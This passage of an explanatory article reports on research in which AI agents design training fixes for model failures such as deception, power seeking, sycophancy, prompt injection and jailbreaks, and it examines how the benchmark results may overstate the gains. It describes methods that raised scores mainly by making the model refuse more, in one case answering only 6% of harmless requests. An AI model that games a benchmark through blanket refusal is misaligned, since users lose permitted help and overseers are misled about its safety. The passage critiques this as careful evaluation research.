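They combined the results using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. A method that made no improvement on one or more benchmarks scored zero. The agents therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

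Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten top-ranked methods also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were closer than others to what the agents had worked on. The one for power seeking used new games from a collection that the agents had already been working on, while the one for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) used a different kind of task.

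The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, they reduced the targeted behaviour for almost every failure. But higher benchmark scores didn't always mean better behaviour in those conversations. The original model scored 7.5 out of 10 for deception, where lower is better. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The best agents also beat proposals from 28 human researchers, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

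### What the ability checks allowed

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. The ability to follow instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, and the social-bias correction also lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. These results are less reassuring than Anthropic's summary, which says that the accepted fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

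The methods passed because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the researchers could rule out chance only for drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could have been noise, but it is unlikely that all ten were, even though some of the corrections started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

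*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a paper on an earlier automated system, reports a much larger loss. With settings that suited another model, Llama 3.1's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To protect Llama's abilities, the system had to devote 85% of the training to ordinary examples, and sycophancy then fell only slightly.

### Correcting for one benchmark

The agents did much worse when they had only one benchmark to improve. In an experiment on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was designed for. On two benchmarks that weren't used to develop it, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

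Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They gave each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark, and the teams proposed 1,188 methods in total. Every team improved its own score, but the winning methods had almost no average effect on the tests they weren't designed for.

Many methods scored well by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods rejected because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In an extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

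Even a test written to be unfamiliar can be too easy. A3 generates its own examples of a failure and sets aside for testing the kinds that differ most from the training data. After A3 corrected a model for sycophancy, the model failed on 5.3% of these. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, it still failed 42.0% of the time, down from 68.0% before the correction. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the first figure would probably have stopped correcting the model.

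Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This time, however, the 65% was measured on the same simulated conversations that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on. The researchers also didn't test whether any of their corrections would last through long training on other tasks, which an early version of a model still has to undergo.
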